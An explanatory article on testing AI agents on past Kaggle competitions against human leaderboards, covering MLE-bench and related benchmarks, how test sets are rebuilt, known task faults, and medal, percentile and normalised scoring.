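# Testing AI Agents on Past Machine Learning Competitions Against Human Leaderboards

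## Data-science competitions and how AI agents are tested on them

In a data-science competition, an organiser publishes some examples with the right answers and others without, then ranks competitors by how close their predictions come to the withheld answers. The best-known host is Kaggle, a website that Anthony Goldbloom and Ben Hamner founded in 2010 and Google bought in 2017. Kaggle had hosted about 10,000 competitions by mid-2025, according to *Kaggle Chronicles* (Bönisch and Losaria, 2025).

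Researchers now test AI agents on past data-science competitions. An agent is a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) that writes code, runs it and acts on the results without step-by-step human direction. The agent receives the original problem and submits predictions, and the researchers check where its score would have placed on the human teams' leaderboard. "The agent won a silver medal" means that its score would have earned silver in the original competition. How much the medal means depends on how the competition worked and what changed when it was turned into a test.

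### One competition from start to finish

The OpenVaccine competition ran on Kaggle in autumn 2020. Messenger RNA vaccines spoil because the RNA breaks apart, and a Stanford-led group wanted a model that could predict where the breaks would occur. *Deep learning models for predicting RNA degradation via dual crowdsourcing* (Wayment-Steele, Kladwang and colleagues, 2022) describes the contest from the organisers' side.

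Users of Eterna, an online platform for designing RNA, had drawn up 3,029 short molecules. The laboratory measured how each one decayed along its first 68 nucleotides (the units of the RNA chain) and found 2,218 molecules with clear enough readings. Of these, 1,179 became the training data: competitors got the sequences together with the measurements and could fit models to them. For the test molecules they had to supply the measurements themselves, as predictions of three numbers per nucleotide, two for decay and one for chemical reactivity. One formula scored every entry:

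$$\mathrm{MCRMSE} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(y_{ij}-\hat{y}_{ij}\right)^2}$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is the measured value of quantity $j$ at nucleotide $i$, $\hat{y}_{ij}$ is the prediction, and $n$ is the number of nucleotides. The formula averages the typical error size for each of the three quantities, so lower scores are better and a perfect entry scores 0.

An entry is a file of predictions, although some Kaggle contests ask for the program instead, and Kaggle runs it to produce the file. Between 10 September and 6 October, 1,636 teams sent 35,806 entries to OpenVaccine, about 22 per team. Kaggle limits how many entries a team may send each day. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) gives five as a common limit. OpenVaccine later became one of the tests for agents in this OpenAI benchmark.

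Kaggle computes two scores for each entry but shows only one while a contest is open. In OpenVaccine, the visible score was based on 400 molecules and determined the ranking on the public leaderboard. The other score was based on separate test data and determined the ranking on the private leaderboard, which Kaggle reveals after the deadline and which alone decides the result. Competitors may choose two of their entries for final scoring; if they don't, Kaggle uses the two with the best public scores, according to a handbook published by Packt. The top ranks earn gold, silver and bronze medals. In contests with a thousand teams or more, bronze medals extend to the top 10 per cent, which would be about 163rd place in OpenVaccine.

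The organisers went further than most to keep the private data secret. They collected a second batch of molecule designs, stopped accepting them three days before the contest opened, and did the laboratory work while it was running. Nobody knew the answers for most of the private test set when the first entries came in. The new molecules also had readings for 102 nucleotides instead of 68, which penalised any model that only worked at the length it had trained on.

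Several teams in the contest, including the top three, built on a notebook (a shareable page of code) that another user had made public. Other users had copied it 936 times by March 2022. This matters for later comparisons because a team's place on a Kaggle leaderboard partly reflects other people's work.

### Why the final ranking uses other data

Every public score reveals a little information about the hidden answers. Suppose a test set holds 1,000 yes-or-no answers and a competitor submits 100 files of coin flips, each of which scores close to 50 per cent. The competitor then reverses every file that scored below half and combines all 100 by majority vote. The combined file's expected public score is about 60 per cent, but on any other data it would still be expected to score 50 per cent, because it contains no knowledge of the problem. At five entries a day, submitting the 100 files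 takes 20 days.

Honest competitors do a milder version of this unintentionally. They try many variants and keep whatever raises the public score, and some of what they keep fits accidents of the public test data, which is overfitting. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) gives the theory for scores between 0 and 1. If a competitor fixes $k$ entries before seeing any score, the probability that at least one public score misses the entry's true quality by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$, where $n$ is the number of test examples. Because this bound shrinks exponentially with $n$, a large test set can score thousands of such entries accurately. But the bound no longer holds once the competitor uses the last score to choose the next entry, and the error of a Kaggle-style leaderboard can then grow with $\sqrt{k}$.

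Kaggle's main defence against overfitting is to rank competitors on data for which they have never seen a score. It also caps the number of entries and, to some extent, rounds the scores it shows. Other platforms do much the same. Hugging Face's *Understanding the leaderboard* describes the same split between public and private data. On DrivenData's forum, where users complained about a limit of three entries in seven days, a reply gives overfitting as the reason for the limit. Blum and Hardt proposed a different fix, releasing a new score only when it beats the competitor's previous best by a clear margin.

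Overfitting does much more damage in some competitions than in others. Kaggle usually splits the test data at random, according to Packt's *Snooping on the leaderboard*, but in M5 Forecasting, a contest to predict Walmart sales, the public and private scores covered different periods. Many leading teams multiplied their forecasts by 1.02 to 1.05 because this improved their public scores and because sales had risen every June in earlier years. In June 2016, sales did not rise as expected. Some teams in the public top 100 fell sharply, while some that had not adjusted their forecasts climbed 1,000 to 5,000 places.

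M5 was an extreme case. Bönisch and Losaria report that, across Kaggle as a whole, an entry's public and private scores differ by an average of 5 to 10 per cent of the range of public scores, though their study has not been peer-reviewed. Blum and Hardt found little overfitting in the one real contest whose entries they examined.

A gap between public and private scores doesn't prove overfitting. In OpenVaccine, where lower scores are better, a simple linear baseline scored 0.392 on the public data and 0.472 on the private data, while the widely copied notebook went from 0.249 to 0.361. The baseline wasn't competing for a leaderboard place and still got worse, so much of the drop in performance probably came from harder molecules in the private data.

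### Agents, scaffolds and a test run

A language model only produces text. To act as an agent, it needs a scaffold, which is a program that prompts the model, runs its code, stores the results and controls what happens next. Huang, Vora and colleagues (2023) built a fairly simple one in *MLAgentBench*. At each step, it sends the model the task description, a list of permitted actions (such as reading a file, editing a script or running a script) and a record of the last three steps. The model must reply in a fixed format, with a reflection on the last result, a research plan, a check on which claims it has confirmed, a thought about what to do now, and a single action. The scaffold carries out the action, adds the output to the record and prompts the model again. The loop ends when the model declares a final answer or runs out of steps or time.

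In MLE-bench, the agent starts each run with a page of instructions, the contest's own problem description and a folder of data. It has 24 hours on a machine with 36 virtual processors, 440 GB of memory and one GPU, the type of chip used to train neural networks. It must save its predictions as one file in a set location. It must train a model to produce them, and may not fill in answers from memory or look up other people's solutions. A grading program then scores the file with the contest's metric and compares the score with the private leaderboard. Two runs of the same agent can end very differently, so Chan and colleagues repeat each experiment at least three times. Researchers often call these repeats "seeds", after the random seeds that distinguish them.

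An MLE-bench agent can use a tool to check whether its file is in a valid format as often as it likes, but the tool returns no score. Human competitors got public scores throughout the contest. The agent has to hold back some of the training data and score itself on that, and this validation score is its only sign of whether a change helped.

### Why evaluators turned to old competitions

Anyone building a test of machine-learning skill from scratch has to invent problems, write graders and pay experts to provide human results for comparison. Kaggle's thousands of past competitions already provide all three. The 75 contests in MLE-bench carried prizes averaging about $26,000, which is some evidence that somebody wanted the problems solved.

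Running an agent through MLE-bench once, at 24 hours per contest, takes 1,800 hours of GPU time. In one such run, OpenAI's o1-preview model read 127.5 million tokens (fragments of words) and wrote 15 million.

AI laboratories care about the results because they build AI partly through ML engineering, which means preparing data, training models and finding out why they perform badly. An agent that did this well could speed up research in medicine or climate science, and also the development of AI. Chan and colleagues worry that agents able to improve their own training code might advance the capabilities of frontier models faster than people can understand the consequences. They proposed MLE-bench as one measure for the safety policies that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published in 2023 and 2024, all of which treated some form of AI autonomy or automated research as a capability to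 watch. They also acknowledged that a Kaggle contest has a clear question, clean data and a metric, whereas real AI research may start without any of these.

### From MLAgentBench to MLE-bench

MLAgentBench, from Stanford in October 2023, was an early attempt that took six of its 13 tasks from Kaggle. The others included standard image and text datasets, open research problems and two exercises in making code run faster. Most tasks supplied a starter script, and a run counted as a success if the agent beat the starter's performance by at least 10 per cent. In a later revision of the paper, the best agent, built on Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, succeeded in 37.5 per cent of runs on average. It succeeded in all eight runs on an introductory house-price task, but its success rate was between 0 and 25 per cent on the four recent Kaggle challenges and a language-modelling problem.

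Huang and colleagues picked recent challenges because the models might not have seen them in training, so the low success rates could reflect unfamiliarity. They could equally reflect harder problems, and the design cannot separate the two. A ten per cent improvement is also easy to achieve over a weak starter script but may be impossible over a good one, and it doesn't show how a competent person would have done.

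Human leaderboards address that last complaint, and several groups began using them in 2024. In April, Weco AI released AIDE, a scaffold built for Kaggle contests, and reported that it beat more than half of human competitors on the contests the company had chosen. Chan and colleagues later estimated that the models available when AIDE was announced would have passed the human median in only about 10 per cent of MLE-bench's contests, which they took as a sign that their own selection was harder. How agents compared with humans depended heavily on which contests were averaged.

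DSBench, by Liqiang Jing and colleagues, followed in September 2024. It built its tasks automatically, so it left out every contest whose data did not fit a simple template. MLE-bench came out in October with 75 contests that engineers had ported by hand. Its best agent, o1-preview running in AIDE, reached at least bronze level in 16.9 per cent of attempts. Most later work builds on MLE-bench.

*AutoKaggle* (Li, Zang and colleagues, 2024) appeared shortly after MLE-bench but did not compare its agents with people. It split the work into six phases, from reading the problem to building the model, and shared it among five specialised agents (Reader, Planner, Developer, Reviewer and Summarizer). Li and colleagues tested it on eight contests with tabular data, meaning data in rows and columns, and left out MLE-bench's tabular contests because they would have taken too much computing time. With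 GPT-4o as the main model, 83 per cent of attempts produced a valid file, against 58 per cent for AIDE. Much of that reliability came from automatic checks on the code after each phase. When Li and colleagues switched the checks off on four of the contests, the completion rate fell from 85 to 10 per cent.

Their headline figure, a "comprehensive score" of 0.82, is much harder to interpret. It is the average of the share of valid files and a performance score, which is $1/(1+s)$ when the contest's metric is an error $s$. An error of 2 in thousands of dollars gives 0.33, while the same error expressed as 2,000 dollars gives almost zero. A medal threshold avoids this problem because it depends only on whether the agent's score beats the scores that people got on the same metric.

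### What changes between the contest and the test

Even with a leaderboard to compare against, an archived test can differ from the original contest in its data, its rivals and its date.

Kaggle often keeps the test answers secret after a contest ends, so agents are tested on different data from the human teams. In most cases, Chan and colleagues made a new test set from part of the published training data and wrote their own grading code. They checked that a sample entry scored about the same on the old and new sets. For OpenVaccine, a test set made from the original training data would contain only short molecules, while the human teams earned their final scores mostly on longer, harder ones. An agent graded on the short molecules but ranked against those human scores would look better than it was.

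The agent is compared with a fixed human leaderboard. The people on it had weeks to work, public scores and each other's notebooks, while an MLE-bench agent has one day, no public scores and no access to those notebooks, which puts it at a disadvantage. However, the people on the leaderboard can't respond to what the agent does or use tools that competitors have adopted since, which helps the agent.

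Being tested after a competition has ended mostly helps the agent, because it can use methods that the human competitors didn't have. For example, an agent tested on an image contest from 2017 can use EfficientNet, a family of image-recognition networks that Google introduced in 2019. EfficientNet is among the technologies that Bönisch and Losaria found most often in competitors' accounts of their solutions. The agent's underlying model may also have trained on the winners' accounts of how they won. Kaggle encourages teams to post these after a contest ends, and Bönisch and Losaria collected 4,419 of them.

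## How past competitions are chosen and rebuilt as test tasks

Each task in MLE-bench has four parts: a problem description copied from the contest's Kaggle pages, a dataset, a grading program and a copy of the private Kaggle leaderboard as it stood in mid-2024. OpenAI's engineers had to write the grading programs and, for most contests, make a new test set.

### From 5,673 contests to 75

Chan and colleagues started in May 2024 from Meta Kaggle, a public record of the site's contests, which listed 5,673 finished ones. They first dropped all community competitions, which users set up themselves and which Kaggle vets less rigorously. This one rule removed about 90 per cent of the list and left 586. They then screened the remainder by hand, and at least two machine-learning engineers from leading AI companies checked every contest in the final set. A contest had to meet nine criteria:

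1. Winning a medal takes machine-learning engineering of a kind that is still relevant.
2. The description is complete enough to work from, without help from the discussion forum or outside material.
3. A local program can compute the metric.
4. The contest has finished.
5. The dataset is not in wide use outside Kaggle. (This excludes MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits.)
6. The training and test data come from the same distribution, so that engineers can cut a new test set from the training data.
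7. The entry is a CSV file, which is a plain table of values, or a program that writes one.
8. Competitors don't need to download data from other websites.
9. The licence allows OpenAI to include the data.

Of the 586 contests, 82 remained, or about one in seven. Seventy-five became the benchmark, and the other seven form a development set that people can use to tune their agents without overfitting to the test contests.

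Most of these criteria are practical. OpenAI needed data it was allowed to use and contests that a computer could run and grade offline. But the criteria also exclude some kinds of difficulty. Criterion 2 rules out contests where part of the work was finding out what the organisers wanted, and criterion 7 rules out those where the entries play games against each other. Criterion 6 rules out contests where the world changes between training and testing. M5 Forecasting, the Walmart contest in which sales stopped following their earlier pattern, is not among the 75.

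Selecting competitions this way could raise or lower an agent's score. Leaving out vague or oddly packaged problems probably raises it, because an agent might fail them before training a model. Leaving out community contests probably lowers it, because many of them are class exercises. The 17 per cent medal rate on MLE-bench was measured on well-specified problems with stable data, so it is not a success rate for Kaggle as a whole, let alone for the work of an AI laboratory.

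### Complexity labels and problem types

Chan and colleagues also labelled each contest's complexity by how long an experienced engineer would need to produce a sensible solution, excluding model training time. They rated 22 of the 75 contests low (less than two hours), 38 medium (two to ten hours) and 15 high (more than ten hours). The estimates assume an engineer working today, because better tools have made many old contests easier. Chan and colleagues expect to revise the labels as tools improve further.

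A sensible solution can fall well short of a medal, and the complexity labels predict medals only roughly. The o1-preview model running in AIDE won medals in 34.3 per cent of attempts at low-complexity contests, 8.8 per cent at medium and 10.0 per cent at high. For this agent, the high-complexity contests were no harder than the medium ones.

Results on individual contests can differ much more from what their labels suggest. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent built at Meta and reported its percentile rank, the share of leaderboard entries that it beat. After 24 hours the agent had beaten every human entry in OpenVaccine, which is labelled high, but about 39 per cent of those in New York City Taxi Fare Prediction, which is labelled low.

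Chan and colleagues count 15 types of problem among the contests, although their breakdown of results lists 19. The types include classifying images, text, audio and video, finding objects in pictures, forecasting, processing signals and training language models. Some types contain very few contests, so a score for "video classification" may be based on one or two contests.

### How the test sets are rebuilt

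In four of the 75 contests, the organisers had published the answers to the original test data, and MLE-bench uses them. The other 71 needed a new test set, and the default was to move 10 per cent of the original training data into it. Chan and colleagues did otherwise where this made no sense.

| Contest | Original training data | Original test data | Test data in MLE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog breeds | 10,222 photos | 10,357 photos | about 1,022 photos (the default) |
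| Toxic comments | 159,571 comments | 153,164 comments | the original test set |
| Taxi fares | 55,423,848 rides | 9,914 rides | 9,914 rides |
| H&M purchases | 733 days | the next 7 days | the last 7 days of the training period |
| Right-whale calls | 4 days of recordings | 3 days | 2 days |
| Kidney segmentation | 8 images | about 10 images | 3 images |
| Vesuvius scrolls | 3 fragments | 2 fragments | 1 fragment |

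Some splits also have to keep related records together. If scans from one patient appear in both the training and test data, a model can score well by recognising the patient. Chan and colleagues therefore split a lung-disease contest by patient and a COVID-19 X-ray contest by study. For a contest on digestive-tract scans, they copied the original split, which placed some patients entirely in the test data and divided the others' scans by day, with the first days in the training data and later days in the test data.

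Every rebuilt test set leaves the agent with less training data than the human teams had. The loss is usually a tenth, but in the whale contest the agent gets two days of recordings instead of four, and in the kidney contest it gets five images instead of eight. This puts the agent at a disadvantage, although a tenth more data would rarely change a result by much.

The taxi contest shows why a fixed percentage doesn't always work. Competitors had to predict taxi fares and had 55 million past rides to learn from. Moving 10 per cent of these to the test set would have given it 5.5 million rides, more than 500 times as many as Kaggle's. Chan and colleagues instead kept the original size of 9,914, which leaves the agent nearly all of the training data and means luck affects scores about as much as it did in the original contest. If errors vary from ride to ride with a standard deviation of $s$,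 their average over $n$ rides has a standard error of $s/\sqrt{n}$, which for 9,914 rides is about 1 per cent of $s$.

### Three kidney images and a crowded leaderboard

For a test set of three images, the same formula gives 58 per cent of $s$. The kidney contest, where teams had to outline structures in large scans of kidney tissue, has a test set of this size.

Suppose that a model's score on such a contest runs from 0 to 1 and varies between images with a standard deviation of 0.03. Its average score then has a standard error of 0.009 over ten images and 0.017 over three. Suppose also that 1,000 human teams entered and that their final scores form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.01, making the leaderboard crowded. If a model's true average would place it 500th, three test images that are easy enough to raise its score by one standard error would move it to about 42nd, which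 earns a silver medal. Three images that are harder by the same amount would move it to about 958th. About a third of the possible choices of three images would move it at least this far up or down. With ten images, a shift of one standard error would move it to about 829th or 171st, and neither rank earns a medal.

These numbers are invented, but the effect is real, and it affects an agent more than it affected the people on the leaderboard. In the original contest, every team was scored on the same images, so a difficult one lowered everyone's score and left the order much the same. The agent is scored on a different set of images, so a difficult one lowers only the agent's score. Repeating the run doesn't fix this, because three runs average out the agent's changes of approach but all use the same three images.

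The Vesuvius contest, in which teams looked for ink in scans of ancient scrolls, is a more extreme case than the kidney contest, because its whole test set is one fragment. A contest on brain tumours has 585 training cases, so a 10 per cent split leaves 58 or 59 for testing. The test set for a contest on locating smartphones consists of recordings from five dates.

Some rebuilt test sets will be easier than the originals by chance and others harder, but over 75 contests these differences should partly cancel out. Chan and colleagues rely on this when they write that they expect agents' scores to be comparable with human ones, "especially on average". Averaging would not remove the bias if rebuilt test sets tend to be easier than the originals.

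### Whether the scores still compare

Chan and colleagues compared how each contest's example entry scored on the old and new test data. They also report that sample and "gold" submissions gave results consistent with the human leaderboards.

The example-entry check is a weak test of whether the new test set is as hard as the original. A Kaggle example entry is usually a placeholder, often with the same value in every row, so its score depends on how the right answers are distributed and hardly at all on how hard they are to predict. If the new test photos in the dog contest were sharper than the old ones but showed the same mix of breeds, the placeholder would score the same on both sets, while a real model would do better on the new one.

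OpenVaccine, where agents face only the shorter kind of molecule, may be an example of this. The contest passed the screening, although the difference between its original training and test data is hard to reconcile with criterion 6. The agent in *AIRA2* ranked first in all three runs after only three hours. It had newer methods than anyone had in 2020, which may explain part of the result. But it beat 1,636 teams on a contest labelled high in complexity, which is reason to suspect the test set before crediting the agent.

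A mismatch could also make a contest harder. In the taxi contest, the same agent's percentile rank was 37 after both three hours and 72 hours. The agent may have been poor at the problem, but a rebuilt test set with messier data than the original would produce the same plateau.

*Agent K*, a paper on a data-science agent of that name, objects that MLE-bench grades on a custom split of the training data, so it is uncertain whether a high rank there would match the result on the original leaderboard. Checks on placeholder files cannot settle this, but it can be tested directly by submitting an agent's predictions to Kaggle, which still scores late entries for many old contests. Kulibaba, Pakhomov and colleagues (2025) did this with six agents in *KompeteAI*. All six won fewer medals on Kaggle's data than on the rebuilt test sets, though with only one run each on 15 contests.

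*MLZero* (2025) adds that MLE-bench prepares its data with scripts, so agents receive tidier files than they would in practice, and that many of the human leaderboards date from a time of weaker hardware and algorithms. Both points are fair, although *MLZero* and *KompeteAI* each promote their own benchmark, which gives them a reason to criticize MLE-bench. The tidy files also matter less when comparing agents with Kaggle teams, since Kaggle usually gave the teams prepared data too.

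### Faults in the prepared tasks

The code that splits the data can have bugs even when the split itself is well chosen. OpenAI lists known problems in 11 of the 75 contests. In four, the files given to agents leak the answers, and the other seven have various other faults.

The speech-recognition contest has the worst of these problems. Its preparation script produces a test set with many more kinds of label than it should have, and it can put recordings of the same speaker in both the training and test sets. The extra labels probably make the task harder and the familiar voices probably make it easier, so it is unclear whether the score is too high or too low.

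In a chemistry contest, competitors predicted the magnetic interaction between pairs of atoms from the molecule's three-dimensional structure. Kaggle supplied the structures for both training and test molecules, but the MLE-bench version leaves the test molecules out of the structure file. An agent with only that file would have to predict without the main evidence. A third contest, on catheter placement in chest X-rays, has columns missing from its example entry, which could mislead an agent about the required format. A fourth, on detecting neutrinos, has files whose checksums (codes that verify a download is intact) don't match.

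The remaining three faults are in the human results. In the toxic-comment contest and two of Kaggle's monthly practice contests, the median team scored almost as well as the winner, so a medal depends on a tiny improvement. All three contests have large test sets, so luck in which examples were chosen matters much less than in the kidney contest. But both practice contests use rebuilt test sets, and if one of these were even slightly easier than the original, an agent could pass hundreds of teams without doing anything better.

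OpenAI has held back the repairs because changing the tasks would make new results incomparable with those already on its leaderboard. It has promised a version 2 with all the fixes and a leaderboard column showing which version each result used. Until then, it asks people who submit results to keep the faulty competitions in their averages.

Some researchers have repaired tasks themselves. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (September 2026) describes repairs to four tasks. One restores the missing molecular structures, and the others remove files that give away answers. The repairs change only the files that the agent sees, not the split or the correct answers. They are sensible, but they mean that two papers can both report results on "MLE-bench" when their agents had different information.

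### Lite, MLE-bench-30 and smaller selections

Many groups run only part of MLE-bench to save computing time and storage, since the full set takes up 3.3 terabytes. For this purpose, OpenAI recommends MLE-bench Lite, which consists of the 22 low-complexity contests. Lite takes up 158 gigabytes, 116 of which come from a single contest on skin cancer. Eight of the 22 contests are image classification, four are text classification and four use tabular data, so Lite covers a narrower range of tasks than the full set, as well as being easier.

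MLE-bench-30 is a harder set of 30 contests, with 5 of low complexity, 20 of medium and 5 of high. OpenAI used it in the system card for GPT-5, the document that describes that model's tests. Hambardzumyan and colleagues chose it because it covers a wider range of difficulty than Lite at a manageable cost.

The choice of subset changes the headline figure a great deal. The o1-preview agent won medals in 34.3 per cent of attempts on Lite and 16.9 per cent on the full benchmark. If the contests in MLE-bench-30 are typical of their complexity labels, its expected result there is

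$$\frac{5 \times 34.3 + 20 \times 8.8 + 5 \times 10.0}{30} \approx 13.3 \text{ per cent.}$$

So the same agent can look two and a half times as good on one subset as on another. The subsets also have different faults. Lite contains all three contests with crowded leaderboards, the catheter contest with its missing columns, and one of the leaking contests. MLE-bench-30 excludes these five but includes the chemistry contest and the other three that leak.

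*EurekAgent* (2026) uses only seven of the 22 contests in Lite. It sorts the 22 into three tiers by how often earlier agents won medals on them, then samples two easy, two medium and three hard ones. This makes the test cheap to run and gives it a sensible spread of difficulty, but with one run per contest, each medal changes the medal rate by 14 percentage points. *EurekAgent* reports a medal rate of 85.7 per cent against 71.4 per cent for the next-best agent, a difference of one medal.

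### Other collections built from past contests

The data-modelling part of DSBench has 74 Kaggle contests, chosen to fit a simple template of a training file, a test file and an example entry. *Agent K* notes that DSBench also makes its own test sets from the training data but doesn't compare results with the Kaggle leaderboard. Omitting the comparison avoids ranking an agent against people who faced different data, but it also means that DSBench doesn't show where the agent would have placed.

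Kulibaba and colleagues designed Kompete-bench to keep the comparison with human competitors and make it fairer. Of its 26 contests, 15 come from MLE-bench Lite, chosen because they are under a gigabyte each and Kaggle still accepts late entries for them. The other 11 date from 2024 and 2025. Competitors in these had almost the same tools and libraries as today's agents, which removes much of the agents' advantage from arriving later. Kaggle scores the entries itself, so the test sets don't need to be rebuilt. But the benchmark depends on Kaggle continuing to accept late entries, and some of the recent contests were still running when it was released, so agents' rankings in those were provisional. The one-gigabyte limit also excludes the large image and video contests that make parts of MLE-bench expensive.

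MLE-Dojo is larger, with over 200 Kaggle challenges covering tables, images, text, audio and time series. Each has hidden answers and a local grader. Developers can use the collection to train agents as well as test them. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) takes training tasks from MLE-Dojo and adds more finished Kaggle contests, using an automated system to make new data splits and write the graders. The aim is a pool that developers can keep refreshing so that models don't overfit to a fixed set of problems.

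Tasks can also come from research competitions at academic conferences, which are closer to open research than most Kaggle contests. Usable ones seem to be scarce, however. MLRC-Bench, which draws on events such as NeurIPS and the KDD Cup, has only seven tasks (*Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems*, 2026).

The biggest collections of 2026 rely on automation. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) presents OpenMLE-Gym, a set of 5,758 tasks from three kinds of source. For some tasks, a program creates a prediction problem from a dataset that someone uploaded to Kaggle. *Frontis-MA1* acknowledges that the quality of these tasks varies. Tasks from real competitions, by contrast, have a problem and a metric that people wrote, and a leaderboard is evidence that other people found the problem workable. OpenMLE-Gym excludes every competition that overlaps with MLE-bench, so a model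 trained on it can still be tested on MLE-bench.

*MLExpert* (2026), from October, automates the kind of selection that OpenAI's engineers did by hand. Its pipeline starts from 11,649 entries in Meta Kaggle and by default keeps finished contests with at least 50 teams and at most 200 gigabytes of data. AI agents then pick candidates from different fields, download the files and write code to prepare and grade each task. Where the test answers are secret, the pipeline holds back part of the labelled data, much as MLE-bench does. When the code fails, the agents receive the errors and fix it.

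The pipeline produced 160 tasks. Human reviewers rejected six because of unresolved problems with labels or scoring, which left 154, about twice as many as MLE-bench's 75. The 4 per cent rejection rate probably understates the share of faulty tasks. Engineers built MLE-bench's tasks carefully by hand, and problems still came to light in 11 of them after other people began to use them.

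## Medals, percentile ranks and normalised scores

A grading program gives an agent's predictions a raw score, such as an accuracy of 0.898 or an average error of four dollars. Raw scores from different contests don't share a scale, so averaging them makes no sense. Researchers instead convert each one into a medal, a place on the human leaderboard, a fraction of the distance to a strong human result, or a rating against other agents. The choice of measure can change how good a submission looks and which of two agents ranks higher.

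### Kaggle's medal rules

The number of places that earn a medal depends on how many teams took part. Chan and colleagues list the rules that Kaggle used in 2024:

| Teams in the contest | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 99 | top 40% | top 20% | top 10% |
| 100 to 249 | top 40% | top 20% | top 10 teams |
| 250 to 999 | top 100 teams | top 50 teams | top 10 teams, plus 0.2% of the field |
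| 1,000 or more | top 10% | top 5% | top 10 teams, plus 0.2% of the field |

The extra 0.2 per cent adds one gold place for every 500 teams. In four invented contests, one from each row, the last places to earn each medal would be:

| Teams | Gold | Silver | Bronze | Share of teams with a medal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 8th | 16th | 32nd | 40% |
| 150 | 10th | 30th | 60th | 40% |
| 500 | 11th | 50th | 100th | 20% |
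| 2,000 | 14th | 100th | 200th | 10% |

An entry that beats 85 per cent of the others would come 13th out of 80 teams and win silver. It would come 76th out of 500 and win bronze, or 301st out of 2,000 and win no medal. Chan and colleagues say the thresholds vary with the number of teams so that a medal represents a similar level of achievement in every contest.

The scale also makes a medal rate hard to interpret without knowing the sizes of the contests. An entry picked at random has a 40 per cent chance of a medal in the field of 80 and a 10 per cent chance in the field of 2,000.

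### Why "any medal" became the headline

Some of the contests in MLE-bench awarded no medals when they ran. Chan and colleagues apply the medal rules to them anyway, so an agent can win gold in a contest where no human received a medal. This keeps the scoring uniform across all 75 contests, although people may have tried less hard when there was no medal to win.

Chan and colleagues chose the share of attempts that earn at least a bronze medal as MLE-bench's headline figure because they wanted a single number that would be hard to max out. They point out that only nine people had won medals in 75 different Kaggle contests by October 2024. A perfect score on MLE-bench would be remarkable, but it would be a different achievement. Those nine people chose which contests to enter and could enter as many as they needed to win 75 medals, whereas an agent has to win a medal in all 75 contests that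 OpenAI picked, with one day for each.

Chan and colleagues make a similar comparison with Kaggle's Grandmaster title, which requires five gold medals. The o1-preview model, using AIDE, averaged seven gold medals per run of the benchmark. They caution that its data, grading and tools differed from those of the original competitors, and that some competitions awarded no medals.

That agent won gold in 9.4 per cent of attempts, silver in 4.1 per cent and bronze in 3.4 per cent. A combined medal count hides this odd pattern. In a contest with 2,000 teams, 100 places earn bronze and 14 earn gold, so an agent whose ranks were spread evenly would win far more bronzes than golds. This agent seems to have done either very well or rather badly. That would happen if newer tools had made some contests easy, or if the rebuilt test sets were easier than the originals.

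### Percentile rank and the human median

Hambardzumyan and colleagues calculate percentile rank as

$$P = 100 \times \frac{N-R}{N-1}$$

where $N$ is the number of entries and $R$ is the submission's rank, with 1 as the best. First place gets 100 and last place gets 0. An agent that comes 126th out of 500 gets 74.9.

*MLEvolve* (Du, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar measure called the "beat ratio". *MLE-Dojo* (Qiang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) uses a "HumanRank" of $1 - p/N$, where $p$ is the rank, so 126th out of 500 gets 74.8 per cent. The formulas are nearly the same, but the procedures differ. *MLE-Dojo* ranks each score on both the public and the private leaderboard and averages the two results. It also keeps the better of two runs, so a model that beat 30 per cent of competitors in one run and 60 per cent in the other gets 60, not the average of 45. The agent also sees its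 score on the test data after each submission, and can submit as often as it likes within its 15 steps. A HumanRank of 60 is therefore easier to reach than a percentile rank of 60 in MLE-bench, where the agent gets no test scores.

The simpler "above median" rate is the share of attempts that score better than the middle entry on the leaderboard. The o1-preview agent's rate was 29.4 per cent. More than half of its above-median attempts won medals, compared with only a fifth of the human teams in the top half of a large contest. This again suggests that the agent tends to do either well or badly.

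Hambardzumyan and colleagues report medal rates but prefer percentile rank for analysis, for three reasons. Percentile rank is continuous, so it can register small differences. It reflects the whole range of performance, whereas a medal shows only whether a result passed a threshold. It also avoids the extra noise from results that fall just above or below a medal boundary.

Medal scores can be very noisy. Suppose an agent in a contest with 2,000 teams is equally likely to come 150th or 250th. It wins bronze only when it comes 150th, so its medal score is either 100 or 0, with a standard deviation of 50 points. Its percentile rank is either 92.5 or 87.5, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. A researcher would need many more runs to detect a real improvement from medals than from percentile ranks.

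Percentile rank gives the same credit for every place gained, even though, as Hambardzumyan and colleagues acknowledge, gains get harder as the percentile rises. In the same contest, climbing from 1,001st to 801st adds ten points, and so does climbing from 201st, one place short of bronze, to first. Almost anyone who has entered a Kaggle contest would consider the second climb much harder. An agent can therefore raise its average percentile by improving in contests where it's still mediocre.

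### Normalised scores

Ranks discard the size of the gap between one entry and the next. A normalised score keeps it:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{\text{reference} - \text{baseline}}$$

The baseline is a trivial or simple solution, which gets 0, and the reference is a strong human result, which gets 1. The formula also works when lower scores are better. If the baseline's error is 10, the reference's is 6 and the agent's is 7, the agent gets $(7-10)/(6-10) = 0.75$. An agent that does worse than the baseline gets a negative score.

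Chan and colleagues used this method in one of their experiments, with the contest's example entry as the baseline and the gold threshold as the reference. DrivenData's "progress to first" measure uses the winner's score as the reference. The winner's score is easier to explain, but one brilliant or lucky team can move the whole scale. The gold threshold is steadier, and an agent that beats it scores more than 1.

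The choice of baseline usually matters more. Example entries tend to be such weak baselines that any competent model gets most of the way to the winner's score, and agents of quite different ability all score above 0.9. This is a particular problem in crowded contests such as the one on toxic comments, where an agent could have a normalised score close to 1 and still rank near the bottom of the leaderboard.

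### Elo ratings

Qiang and colleagues also give each model an Elo rating, a system that began in chess. It treats each contest as a match between two models and looks only at which one did better. Under the standard formula, the probability that model A beats model B is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are their ratings. On the tasks from MLE-bench Lite, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was rated 1257 and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini 753, which gives Gemini a 95 per cent chance of winning.

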